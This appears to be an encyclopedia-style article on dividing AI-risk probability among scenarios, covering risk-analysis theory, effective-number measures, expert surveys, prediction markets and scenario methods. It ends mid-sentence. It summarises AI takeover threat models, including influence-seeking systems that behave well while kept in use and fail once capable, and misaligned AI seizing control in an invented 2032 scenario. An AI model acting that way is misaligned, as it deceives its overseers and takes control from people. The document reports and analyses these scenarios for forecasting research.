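# Weighing many unlikely AI outcomes against a few likely ones

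## Scenarios, outcomes and what it means for none to dominate

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often list possible futures and give each a probability. A list might include a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, a war that AI makes worse, and decades of growing prosperity. Forecasters disagree about how likely each future is. They also differ in how they spread the probability, with some putting most of it on one future and others dividing it among many. The spread matters for preparation because a safeguard against one future may be useless against another. Work on how to weigh many unlikely outcomes against a few likely ones comes from engineering risk analysis, psychology, probability theory and decision theory.

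A forecaster can consistently think that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely and that every particular story of it is unlikely. Similarly, a homeowner can be nearly sure of needing some expensive repair in the next five years while thinking it improbable that the roof will need one, or the boiler, or the drains. Good outcomes can also be likely overall even if each way they might come about, such as through medicine, cheap energy or something else, is unlikely. Researchers on AI risk who answered a 2021 survey held roughly this view about catastrophe. Someone who hears the stories one at a time and finds each far-fetched may wrongly conclude that the whole worry is far-fetched.

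### An example with six cases

Ana, an invented forecaster, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She defines a catastrophe as an event in which AI plays an essential part and at least a billion people die. Such a catastrophe is an *outcome*, a state of the world at the end of a course of events. A *scenario* is a description of a course of events that leads to an outcome, and many scenarios can lead to the same outcome.

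Ana describes five scenarios and adds a sixth case, the *catch-all*, for "anything not listed". Her six cases form a *partition* of catastrophe, meaning that they do not overlap and together they leave nothing out. Adding "no catastrophe" as a seventh case gives her a partition of everything that could happen by 2100. A misaligned AI system might start a war to weaken its human opponents, and if Ana counts that history under both takeover and war, her probabilities will add up to more than the chance of a catastrophe. She can avoid this by counting each history only under the event that set it off.

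A second invented forecaster, Ben, agrees with Ana about the 25% and about the list. He divides the probability very differently.

| Case | Ana, overall | Ana, given a catastrophe | Ben, overall | Ben, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 4% | 16% | 22.5% | 90% |
| War made worse by AI | 4% | 16% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI | 4% | 16% | 0.5% | 2% |
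| Violent seizure of power by a group using AI | 4% | 16% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Collapse of food and power systems run by AI | 4% | 16% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Catch-all: anything not listed | 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

The "given a catastrophe" columns show *conditional probabilities*, the probability of one thing if another is true. Each is the scenario's overall probability divided by the probability of a catastrophe, so the figure for Ana's war is 4% divided by 25%, or 16%. Ben has a *dominant scenario*, one that accounts for a large share of the probability by itself. Ana has a small version of a *long tail*, a set of scenarios that are each unlikely but together account for a substantial share. A real long tail may include dozens of scenarios.

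These percentages are degrees of confidence rather than frequencies, since the years to 2100 will happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used a lottery to define such numbers. A blindfolded person draws one coupon from a basket of mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1000. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence that person has that the coupon will be numbered 632 or lower. Ana is as confident of a catastrophic war as she would be of drawing a coupon numbered 40 or lower.

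### Overall probability, conditional share and harm

Ben could truthfully say that the takeover scenario has a probability of 22.5% or 90%. The first is its overall probability, and the second is its probability given that a catastrophe occurs. Confusing the two can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose a third forecaster, Chloe, thinks a catastrophe has only a 2% chance but agrees with Ben that 90% of that chance is takeover. Her overall probability of takeover is then 1.8%. Chloe thinks takeover is less than half as likely as Ana does, even though it dominates Chloe's catastrophe scenarios and is only one of several in Ana's.

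Naming a scenario loosely adds to the confusion. Ana might think there is a 12% chance of a great war that AI makes worse, and a one-in-three chance that such a war would kill a billion people. Then 12%, 33%, 4% and 16% are all correct answers to some question about "the war scenario", but only 4% and 16% describe the scenario in her table, which includes the catastrophic ending.

A scenario with a small share of the probability can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that a takeover would kill all eight billion people and that each of the other cases would kill one billion. Ana's expected deaths, the sum of each probability times the deaths in that case, come to 320 million from takeover and 210 million from everything else. Takeover therefore accounts for 16% of her conditional probability but about 60% of her expected deaths. It dominates her expected harm even though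 no scenario dominates her probabilities, so the claim that "no scenario dominates" means little until its author says which of the two it refers to.

### Risk as a complete set of triplets

Engineers had to keep probability and harm apart long before anyone made forecasts about advanced AI. According to Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

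R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Ana's table becomes such a set once she adds a column for deaths. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still characterises risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, and cites the 1981 paper for this.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence, and preferred probability *and* consequence. Multiplication treats a 4% chance of a billion deaths as equal to a 0.5% chance of eight billion, since both come to 40 million expected deaths, but humanity could recover only from the first. Instead of a single number, they proposed a risk curve. An analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get the chance of at least a given amount of damage. For Ana, the chance of at least eight billion deaths is 4%, and the chance of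 at least one billion is 25%.

The curve doesn't show how many scenarios lie behind each point. If Ana divides her war scenario into nuclear and conventional war, and either would kill a billion people, the curve stays the same. Whether the probability sits in one scenario or twenty therefore doesn't matter for estimating how much damage to expect, but it does matter for choosing safeguards, because most safeguards work against particular scenarios.

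The definition also depends on the list of scenarios being complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American study of nuclear accidents published in 1975, had argued that the possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in what the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method. They noted that what they had been calling scenarios were really categories (a "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes), so they could add one more category, number N+1, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. This makes the set "logically complete", and the remaining problem is what probability to give the extra category. TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* now teaches the N+1 scenario as common practice.

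Later versions of the definition have a subscript c, for "complete", after the closing bracket. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, explained it as a reminder that the analyst wants all possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its report on the Fukushima nuclear accident, gives the same explanation.

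Listing all scenarios is different from listing all the important ones. Any list with a catch-all is logically complete, even one that consists only of "takeover" and "anything else", which is nearly useless. A list names all the important scenarios only if its catch-all contains nothing of great importance, and nobody can check that by reading the list. A catch-all is still useful when its contents are unknown. If Ana deleted hers, she would have to lower her probability of catastrophe to 20%, or keep it at 25% and raise each named scenario from 4% to 5%. Either way, she would be claiming knowledge she does not have. But the catch-all has no well-founded damage figure, since nobody has described the events in it. The billion deaths in Ana's calculation are only the minimum that her definition of catastrophe allows.

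### The effective number of scenarios

Ana and Ben both have six cases, so counting cases does not tell them apart. A better count comes from ecology, where researchers want to know how diverse a forest is when a few species are common and most are rare. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, builds it from the rarity of each species, which is 1 divided by its share pᵢ of the population. The average rarity, taken as a geometric mean in which each species counts in proportion to its share, is

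D = (1/p₁)^p₁ × (1/p₂)^p₂ × … × (1/pₙ)^pₙ

This equals e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. With scenarios in place of species, D is the *effective number of scenarios*. The name is already used in finance, where R Documentation's *Effective Number of Scenarios* describes a function that returns less than 100 for 100 market scenarios of unequal weight.

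The result has a plain reading. As van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, puts it, the effective number is the number of types in a perfectly balanced collection with the same diversity. It runs from 1, when one case has all the probability, up to n, when all n cases are equally likely. For the two forecasters, using the shares given a catastrophe:

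- Ben: (1/0.9)^0.9 × (1/0.02)^0.1 = 1.10 × 1.48 ≈ 1.6
- Ana: (1/0.16)^0.8 × (1/0.2)^0.2 = 4.33 × 1.38 ≈ 6.0

Ben has six cases on paper and effectively fewer than two. Ana has effectively six.

Entropy alone would put Ana and Ben in the same order, but its exponential behaves more like a count. Leinster gives the example of a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Entropy falls by only 17%, while the effective number falls by 90%, from a million to a hundred thousand.

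A high effective number does not rule out a dominant scenario. If, given a catastrophe, one scenario has a 50% probability and fifty others have 1% each, the effective number is about 14, so it helps to report the largest share as well. The effective number also depends on which possibilities are included. Adding "no catastrophe" as a single case with 75% probability lowers Ana's effective number to 2.7 and raises Ben's to 2.0, which removes most of the contrast between them.

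### Splitting a scenario raises the number

Ben's takeover scenario is broad. He could divide it into a sudden takeover and a gradual one, at 45% each, without changing any of his beliefs, and his effective number would rise from 1.6 to 3.0. It follows from what Leinster calls the chain rule that dividing a scenario with share w into k equally likely parts multiplies the effective number by k^w. Splitting a scenario therefore has more effect the larger its share. Halving one of Ben's 2% scenarios would raise his number by only about 1%, but dividing takeover into six equally likely versions would raise it to 8.2, above Ana's 6.0. Ana could merge her five named scenarios into "a catastrophe of a kind people have already described", with 80%, and her number would fall to 1.6.

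So whether there is a long tail always depends on how the outcomes are divided. Each forecaster now looks like the other because they have divided the outcomes differently, not because they have exchanged any beliefs about the world. (Splitting a list also tends to shift the probabilities people assign, but that is a psychological bias on top of the arithmetic.) Risk analysis doesn't supply one correct way to divide outcomes either. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observed that different methods of finding scenarios can give different sets for the same underlying problem. The catch-all is an extreme case, because it counts as one item however many futures it contains. If Ana's catch-all held ten equally likely futures, her effective number would be 9.5.

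One remedy is to account for how similar the scenarios are. Ecologists have the same problem when a geneticist reclassifies one species as two, and Leinster deals with it by giving each pair of species a similarity between 0 and 1. Two identical species then count as one, and two nearly identical species count as only slightly more than one. If Ben rates sudden and gradual takeover as 0.9 similar, splitting them raises his effective number from 1.6 to 1.7, instead of to 3.0. Some arbitrariness remains because Ben has to defend the 0.9, but he is now arguing about the scenarios themselves rather than how many lines he gave them.

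The correction can be large enough to reverse a trend. Van Dam applied both kinds of count to American census data with 147 types of industry. The plain effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960. After discounting for the occupations that industries share, van Dam found a steady decline since 1900, from about 10 to 4.

Comparing scenarios in pairs can still miss whether all of them share the same element. Van Dam imagines three industries that employ three occupations each, where any two industries have exactly one occupation in common. The shared occupation may be the same for all three industries or different for each pair, and the pairwise similarities are identical in both cases. Van Dam's own measure gives the first case a higher diversity score, 2.08 against 1.89, because it involves seven occupations rather than six. Someone looking for a safeguard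 against three AI scenarios would probably consider the first case less diverse, because if all three scenarios need the same step, such as the theft of a particular AI model, preventing that step prevents all three.

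## How experts and markets divide AI outcomes among scenarios

Ana's even spread is close to the average view of a group of specialists. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, most of them at research organisations in the field. They asked each researcher to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. Seventy-five replied, and the three published a summary in 2021. No published survey has repeated this design since, so the latest answers of this kind are from more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

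### The 2021 survey

An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted one as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Their definition covered catastrophes that AI causes directly and those in which it is only a necessary contributor. It also covered a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that its prospects never recover.

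Three of the five scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals. In "Superintelligence", named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The other two come from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well while doing so keeps them in use, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander's post about the survey, gives the example of a robot policeman that is told to reduce the crime rate and responds by making crimes harder to report.

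The remaining two scenarios do not require misaligned AI. In "War", humans destroy their own future in a conflict that would not have been catastrophic without AI, perhaps because AI had undermined nuclear deterrence. In "Misuse", someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, for example by designing a pathogen. Exclusions were meant to keep the scenarios from overlapping. An outcome involving hostile or influence-seeking systems did not count under the easy-to-measure scenario, and misuse within an AI-driven war counted only as war.

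As a group, respondents favoured none of the five scenarios over the rest, and they gave the largest share to "other scenarios". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios". Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

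All of these probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe happening. According to Astral Codex Ten, which drew on the unpublished full paper, the respondents' median probability of such a catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians gives each named scenario an overall probability of about 1%, but this figure is rough because the respondent who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

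Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank highest, since people could do terrible things with AI before anyone builds the more futuristic systems. The order of events may also help explain why 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that these respondents might still find the scenario as plausible as before, but now expect another catastrophe to happen first.

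### Individual uncertainty and group disagreement

A group's average forecast can spread probability evenly across scenarios even if no member's forecast does. Suppose three forecasters, Dana, Eli and Fay, divide the probability of a catastrophe among three scenarios.

| | Takeover | War | Pandemic | Effective number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Eli | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.9 |
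| Fay | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | |

Dana, Eli and Fay disagree, and each has a dominant scenario, but their average has none. Three undecided forecasters who each gave every scenario a probability of one third would have the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether forecasters disagree or are all unsure.

The effective number of scenarios can separate these two sources of spread. If every member of a group counts equally, then

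D(average) = G × B

where D(average) is the effective number for the group's average, G is the geometric mean of the members' own effective numbers, and B is the effective number of distinct opinions. B is 1 if everyone gives the same probabilities. It equals the number of people if no two of them give any probability to the same scenario. For Dana, Eli and Fay, 3.0 is about 1.9 × 1.6. For the undecided forecasters it is 3.0 × 1. (Ecologists use the same equation to divide the variety of species in a region into the variety within each site and the differences between sites.)

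The distinction matters to anyone acting on the average. The undecided forecasters would willingly split a budget evenly among three safeguards. Dana would accept that split only as a compromise, because she thinks most of the money would go to the wrong safeguards. Dana, Eli and Fay also have more to gain from talking to each other than the undecided forecasters do, since at least two of them are backing the wrong scenario and one may know something the others don't. An outsider with no reason to trust one of the three over the others might still give each scenario a one-third probability, but that would reflect the outsider's own uncertainty, which none of the three shares.

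The 2021 respondents fell between these two groups. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put the figure at about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different case. Complete agreement would have made it zero.

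Individual answers were also fairly lopsided. 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which leaves at least 70% for the other three if they filled in all six. These respondents clearly favored some scenarios over others, but no single scenario need dominate, since 70% split equally among three is only about 23% each. The published data are summary statistics rather than each person's full division, so outsiders cannot work out B for the survey.

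Individual respondents were also quite unsure of their own estimates. They rated their confidence from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6, the confidence one has about a fair die, and the median rating was 2. Someone who gives war a 60% chance with a confidence of 2 considers war the most likely scenario but would probably not defend that view very hard.

People's jobs explain only a little of the disagreement. Respondents in government and policy leaned towards war and misuse, and those in technical work towards misaligned AI, but Astral Codex Ten put the gap at about 10% versus 15%. People's answers for different scenarios were also only weakly correlated, so the respondents do not seem to have divided into a few schools of thought.

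A more recent survey found a much sharper split, though on a different question. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, reported what foreign policy experts expect by 2035. 46% thought that only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54% thought that dozens of states and other groups would. Averaging their answers would suggest a moderately concentrated industry, but few chose anything in between. Brandt and Segal attributed the split to two incompatible views, one that progress will keep requiring enormous computing power and the other that some breakthrough will make advanced models small and cheap.

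### Why the medians do not add up to 100%

The survey's six medians add up to between 72.5% and 80%, which is short of 100% even though nobody made a mistake. Medians can fall short in this way even when each person's probabilities add up to 100%. For example, the medians of Dana, Eli and Fay's answers add up to only 30%.

A median does not depend on how far the higher answers lie above it. If most people give a scenario 10% and a few give it 70%, the median is still 10%. When a different small group gives each scenario a high probability, none of the medians reflects those high answers. Means include them, which is why the means in the survey were higher.

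If every respondent filled in every scenario, the means would add up to 100%, but the survey's published means add up to at least 103%. Rounding could explain a little of the excess. A more likely reason is that the authors asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean comes from a slightly different set of people.

The same arithmetic affects conclusions about which scenario dominates. The median respondent gave 50% to the three misaligned-AI scenarios together, although the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. Merging those scenarios into one, "misaligned AI takes control", therefore gives the typical respondent a dominant scenario. The even spread across scenarios depended partly on the survey listing three scenarios for misaligned AI and one for war.

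Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that their survey had several weaknesses, especially that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive. A reader also pointed out that their definition of catastrophe seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that involves no advanced AI, if a well-aligned AI system would have prevented it. The team had meant to include such cases, but conceded that respondents may not have read the question that way. They said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and advised treating the numbers only as indications of what researchers find plausible.

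Another limitation is that the respondents had chosen careers in AI safety and governance, so they were more worried than AI researchers in general. This most directly affects the 10% overall figure. It may also affect how they divided probability among the scenarios, because people who entered the field after reading about misaligned AI had probably spent more time thinking about those scenarios than about war.

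### Surveys since 2021

Later surveys have mostly asked related but different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

Some researchers have asked for a full division of probability, but among grades of outcome rather than scenarios. In a 2022 survey, Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, asked machine learning researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. The average answers were:

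| Effect on humanity | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 24% |
| More good than bad | 26% |
| Roughly neutral | 18% |
| More bad than good | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 14% |

This distribution looks almost as flat as the one in the 2021 survey, and again a minority with strong views accounts for some of the flatness. The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%, far below the 14% average. About 9% of respondents gave that outcome a probability of at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016, and they alone contribute at least 4.5 of the average's 14 percentage points.

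Many respondents were nevertheless unsure whether outcomes would be good or bad. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. These figures don't distinguish between scenarios, because extinction by war and extinction by misaligned AI both count as "extremely bad".

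Other researchers have collected votes or common expectations about causes or particular risks, without asking respondents to divide probability among them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, experts picked their top three concerns from 24, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) lists the causes of a major harm event that its panel most often expected.

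AI models gave the most lopsided answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Each model also had to choose the most likely main cause from four options: rogue AI, a competitive race to deploy AI, failures within organisations, and malicious use. At the models' default settings, 88% of the answers named rogue AI, 10% named the race, and almost none named the other two.

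Each vote records only which cause a model rated most likely, so it doesn't follow that the models put an 88% probability on rogue AI. If every model assigned 28% to rogue AI and 24% to each of the other three causes, all 241 would vote for rogue AI, even though each had assigned a 72% probability to the other causes combined.

The answer options also affect the results. Kauk's "Rogue AI" option combines flawed objectives, power-seeking and deception, which the 2021 survey split across three scenarios, and the models could not choose "other". The 241 models also can't be counted as independent opinions because, as Kauk pointed out, their answers probably reflect their training data, which may include published expert surveys.

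### A market on good outcomes

Survey researchers have studied good outcomes less, but a betting market offers a rough division of them. On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and an option's price serves as the traders' estimate of its probability. In the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, turns out well, and they bet on why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who is pessimistic about the outcome, wrote fifteen possible reasons, lettered A to O. Another option covers "something wonderful" that no listed option describes well.

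To count as "okay" in the market, an outcome must spare existing humans from death and other awful fates, and the future must contain at least 20% of the value of the best achievable future. In *Arguably the most important topic*, a 2023 forum discussion of the market, commenters objected that a flourishing human civilisation spread over hundreds of galaxies might fail this test. The market is therefore about the routes to a nearly ideal future, and it excludes many futures that most people would call good.

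The table shows the main prices at three moments, identified by how many people had traded by then.

| Reason for the okay outcome | 559 traders (second half of 2025) | 585 traders (later in 2025) | 593 traders (by February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly simple training on human data produces a kind AI | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough to solve each problem before it becomes deadly | 8% | 5% | 18% |
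| Something not well described by any option | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Ordinary work on aligning AI with human goals succeeds in the time available | 15% | 7% | 9% |
| AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| An AI that nobody could align happens to want a good universe | 3% | 33% | 1.3% |

By February 2026 every other option was at 6% or less. No reason dominated, and the effective number of scenarios was about nine or ten. As in the 2021 survey, the catch-all had one of the larger shares, but that share is hard to interpret because, under the rules, the catch-all's meaning may change whenever someone adds an option.

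The last row is a good reason not to trust the prices much. Within months, the price for a lucky accident with an unaligned AI went from 3% to 33% and back down to 1.3%. No discovery about AI explains these swings. One trader reported pushing the option from 1% to 8% alone, and another complained in the Manifold comments that the probabilities were very easy to move. Someone who checked the market when the price was 33% would have concluded that good outcomes have a leading scenario, and a few months later that their probability is spread across many unlikely ones.

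Betting markets can be accurate because people who are right make money from people who are wrong. But this market doesn't close until 2200, and there may be nothing to pay out if AGI never has an okay outcome. Until then, traders can profit only from price changes, which they can do by predicting what other traders will think, without knowing anything about AGI. One trader called the market a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose.

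Even if traders survive to collect, they might disagree over which option won. Several of the reasons could be true together. For example, AI systems might do the alignment research during a period of gradual progress. One option is explicitly worded as compatible with the others, and a commenter in *Arguably the most important topic* expected several of the leading options to contribute to success. Because the prices must still add up to 100%, they partly measure which description traders expect the judge to prefer.

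Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes the equivalent market on bad outcomes, in which traders bet on how AI would kill everyone if it did. The leading option was that AI would gradually monopolise resources, and an engineered pandemic came second. This market has an even more obvious problem, because nobody who bets correctly will be alive to collect. A reader replied that such markets are "mana-weighted polls", in which traders with more play money have more votes.

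### Good and bad outcomes in one list

The survey's scenarios all end in catastrophe and the Manifold options all end well, so neither set covers the whole future. For a list that does, forecasters have turned to *Five Worlds of AI*, in which the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe five possible worlds without giving them probabilities. Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts rather than bet, uses the list in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Manifold has two markets on it, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* with 77 traders and *Which AI future will we get?* with 69. The Metaculus figures below are from 2025, when the question had 230 forecasters.

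| World | Metaculus | Manifold, 77 traders | Manifold, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: progress stalls and AI disappoints | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama: AI stays a tool and does great good | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia: AI stays a tool and does great harm | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia: autonomous AI acts like benevolent gods | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse: AI causes human extinction or similar | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
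| Effective number of worlds | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The three forecasts have similar effective numbers. Each spreads the probability widely, and no world reaches 40%. But they differ greatly over which worlds are likely. Extinction is the least likely world in one Manifold market and the second most likely in the other, at more than four times the price. Metaculus users forecast for 2050 and Manifold traders for 2150, which might explain why Metaculus users give autonomous, godlike AI a lower probability than one of the markets does. The difference in years can't explain the gap between the two Manifold markets, which have the same list of worlds and the same closing year. Some of that gap may come from the dates of the prices, and some from the small number of traders.

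It can also be unclear which world an outcome belongs to. Aaronson and Barak noted that humanity could move from one world to another over time, so a pleasant Futurama in 2050 might be a dystopia by 2150. One trader wondered whether AI would count as having fizzled if a world war stopped its development. Another asked what would happen if there were several godlike AI systems and only some were benevolent. The list has no catch-all category. If none of the five worlds fits, the smaller market's creator will choose the closest one. The creator has described that market as being as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

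## Methods for listing possible AI futures

The 2021 survey took its three misaligned-AI scenarios from a book and an essay, and one writer supplied nearly all the options in the Manifold market on good outcomes. Other writers would have listed different futures, and forecasters can assign probability only to the listed futures or to a catch-all option. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin surveyed tools for imagining what AI might lead to and concluded that none can reliably predict the future, but that they can widen the range of futures people consider. The tools differ in how they produce a list and in how sure the user can be that it is complete.

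### Logical trees

A logical tree divides the possibilities with yes-or-no questions, so every future belongs on exactly one branch. Ana, the invented forecaster, could use such a tree instead of her six cases to divide AI catastrophes.

| Did people set out to kill on a large scale? | Next question | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Did they act for a government? Yes | Wars and massacres by states |
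| Yes | Did they act for a government? No | Terrorism, violent coups and other private violence |
| No | Did AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant them to have? Yes | Takeover and other harm from misaligned AI |
| No | Did AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant them to have? No | Collapse of food and power systems, and everything else |

These four branches cover every possibility and do not overlap. If a misaligned AI system provokes a war between governments, the first two answers place that history under war, so Ana never reaches the question about AI goals.

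The drawback is that the branches are vague. The last one is effectively a catch-all, and the others contain unlisted futures too. A terrorist attack by a method nobody has yet imagined would have gone into Ana's old catch-all, but in the tree it counts as private violence. This can be an advantage, because she may have some idea how often private groups attempt mass killing even if she can't guess their methods. Further questions make the branches more specific, but asking ten yes-or-no questions on every branch produces 1,024 endings, and at least one of them will still be defined only by what did not happen.

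The tree is complete only if each question has a clear answer. "Will AI be safe?" does not, since a system might behave well nearly all the time. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, therefore gave its yes-or-no questions explicit thresholds. It counts AI research as automated, for example, if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast. (Engineers' fault trees look similar, but their branches are usually known causes of a failure, so they are complete only if someone adds a branch for other causes.)

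### Two-axis scenarios

To make a two-axis set of scenarios, an author picks two important uncertainties, gives each two possible outcomes and writes a story for each of the four combinations. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did this for the global governance of AI. One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access. The world achieves both in the best scenario and neither in the worst, and in the remaining two it sacrifices one to achieve the other.

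The four boxes cover as many possible futures as a tree with two questions, but the stories cover fewer because each describes only one of the many histories that would fit in its box. For example, a world with safe, widely shared AI might have superhuman systems or only slightly better versions of today's.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses two axes to present a larger set of possible futures. One axis is whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and the other is whether a single developer dominates or several compete. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five core scenarios, each with two endings.

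| Core scenario | One ending | Other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI reaches technical limits | Cheap, useful AI spreads after an investment bust | Freely available models set off a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI: a few companies dominate | Digital workers bring growth at the expense of human ones | Companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy: a major incident slows development | Progress continues under control | Competition undermines the pause |
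| Arms Race: the US and China compete | War | A long standoff |
| Take-off: AI rapidly improves AI | Prosperity largely run by AI | Misaligned AI takes over |

The two axes help readers navigate the set, but they can't have generated it, because two axes give only four combinations and the set has five scenarios and ten endings. They also miss some of its most important differences. The two Take-off endings share the same history until early 2030, with very fast progress and strong American and Chinese competitors. In one, people live in abundance and pause to consider what future they want. In the other, AI systems seize control in 2032, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain, confined to comfortable reserves. The endings differ in whether the AI systems' goals are compatible with human ones, which neither axis covers.

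### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis lists possible futures when there are many uncertainties. An analyst chooses the *dimensions* along which futures differ, lists the possible *conditions* of each, and combines them in every possible way. The analyst then removes combinations whose conditions contradict each other and groups the rest into a readable number of scenarios.

| Dimension | Conditions |
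|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Slow, steady, sudden |
| Leading developers | One company, several companies, governments |
| Access to the best models | Secret, sold as a service, free to download |
| Control of AI systems | Reliable, patchy, lost |
| Relations between great powers | Cooperation, rivalry, war |
| Regulation of AI | None, national laws, a binding world treaty |

Six dimensions with three conditions each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If the analyst decides that great powers at war could not also keep to a binding world treaty on AI, every combination containing those two conditions is ruled out. The two conditions fix two dimensions and leave the other four free, so this removes 3⁴ = 81 combinations and 648 remain.

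The analyst might also decide that governments leading the field would never let anyone download their best models. These two outcomes also occur together in 81 combinations, but the analyst has already removed 9 of those because they contain the war-and-treaty pair. Removing the other 72 leaves 576.

Judging pairs saves a lot of work, because there are only 135 pairs of conditions from different dimensions here, compared with 729 full combinations. The saving grows quickly as the analyst adds dimensions. But three conditions can be impossible together even if any two of them are compatible, so a careful analyst also checks some triples.

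The full grid covers every future as long as the conditions listed for each dimension cover every possibility, but it cannot distinguish futures that differ only in ways the dimensions leave out. The example has no dimension for public opinion, so a future in which the public welcomes AI may share a box with one in which people riot against it. Striking out combinations that seem impossible adds the risk of removing a future that could happen.

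#### A survey-based study of AI

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes possible AI futures along 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the kind of organisation that builds it and the strength of international governance. Four dimensions have four possible conditions each and the other ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

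AI researchers, risk analysts and others rated each condition, returning 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. A sudden leap in AI capabilities got the highest impact rating, 88 out of 100, but only 45 for likelihood. Wide distribution of advanced AI among several powers got 66 for likelihood, compared with 38 for concentration in one place.

Nobody could read 15 million scenarios, so the team worked with pairs and gave each pair the average of its two ratings. General AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition had 0.55, so together they got 0.53. A clustering program grouped 1,120 pairs with similar scores. (That number is hard to reproduce, since the 46 conditions in the paper's table form only 1,035 distinct pairs.) The team built four futures from the groups:

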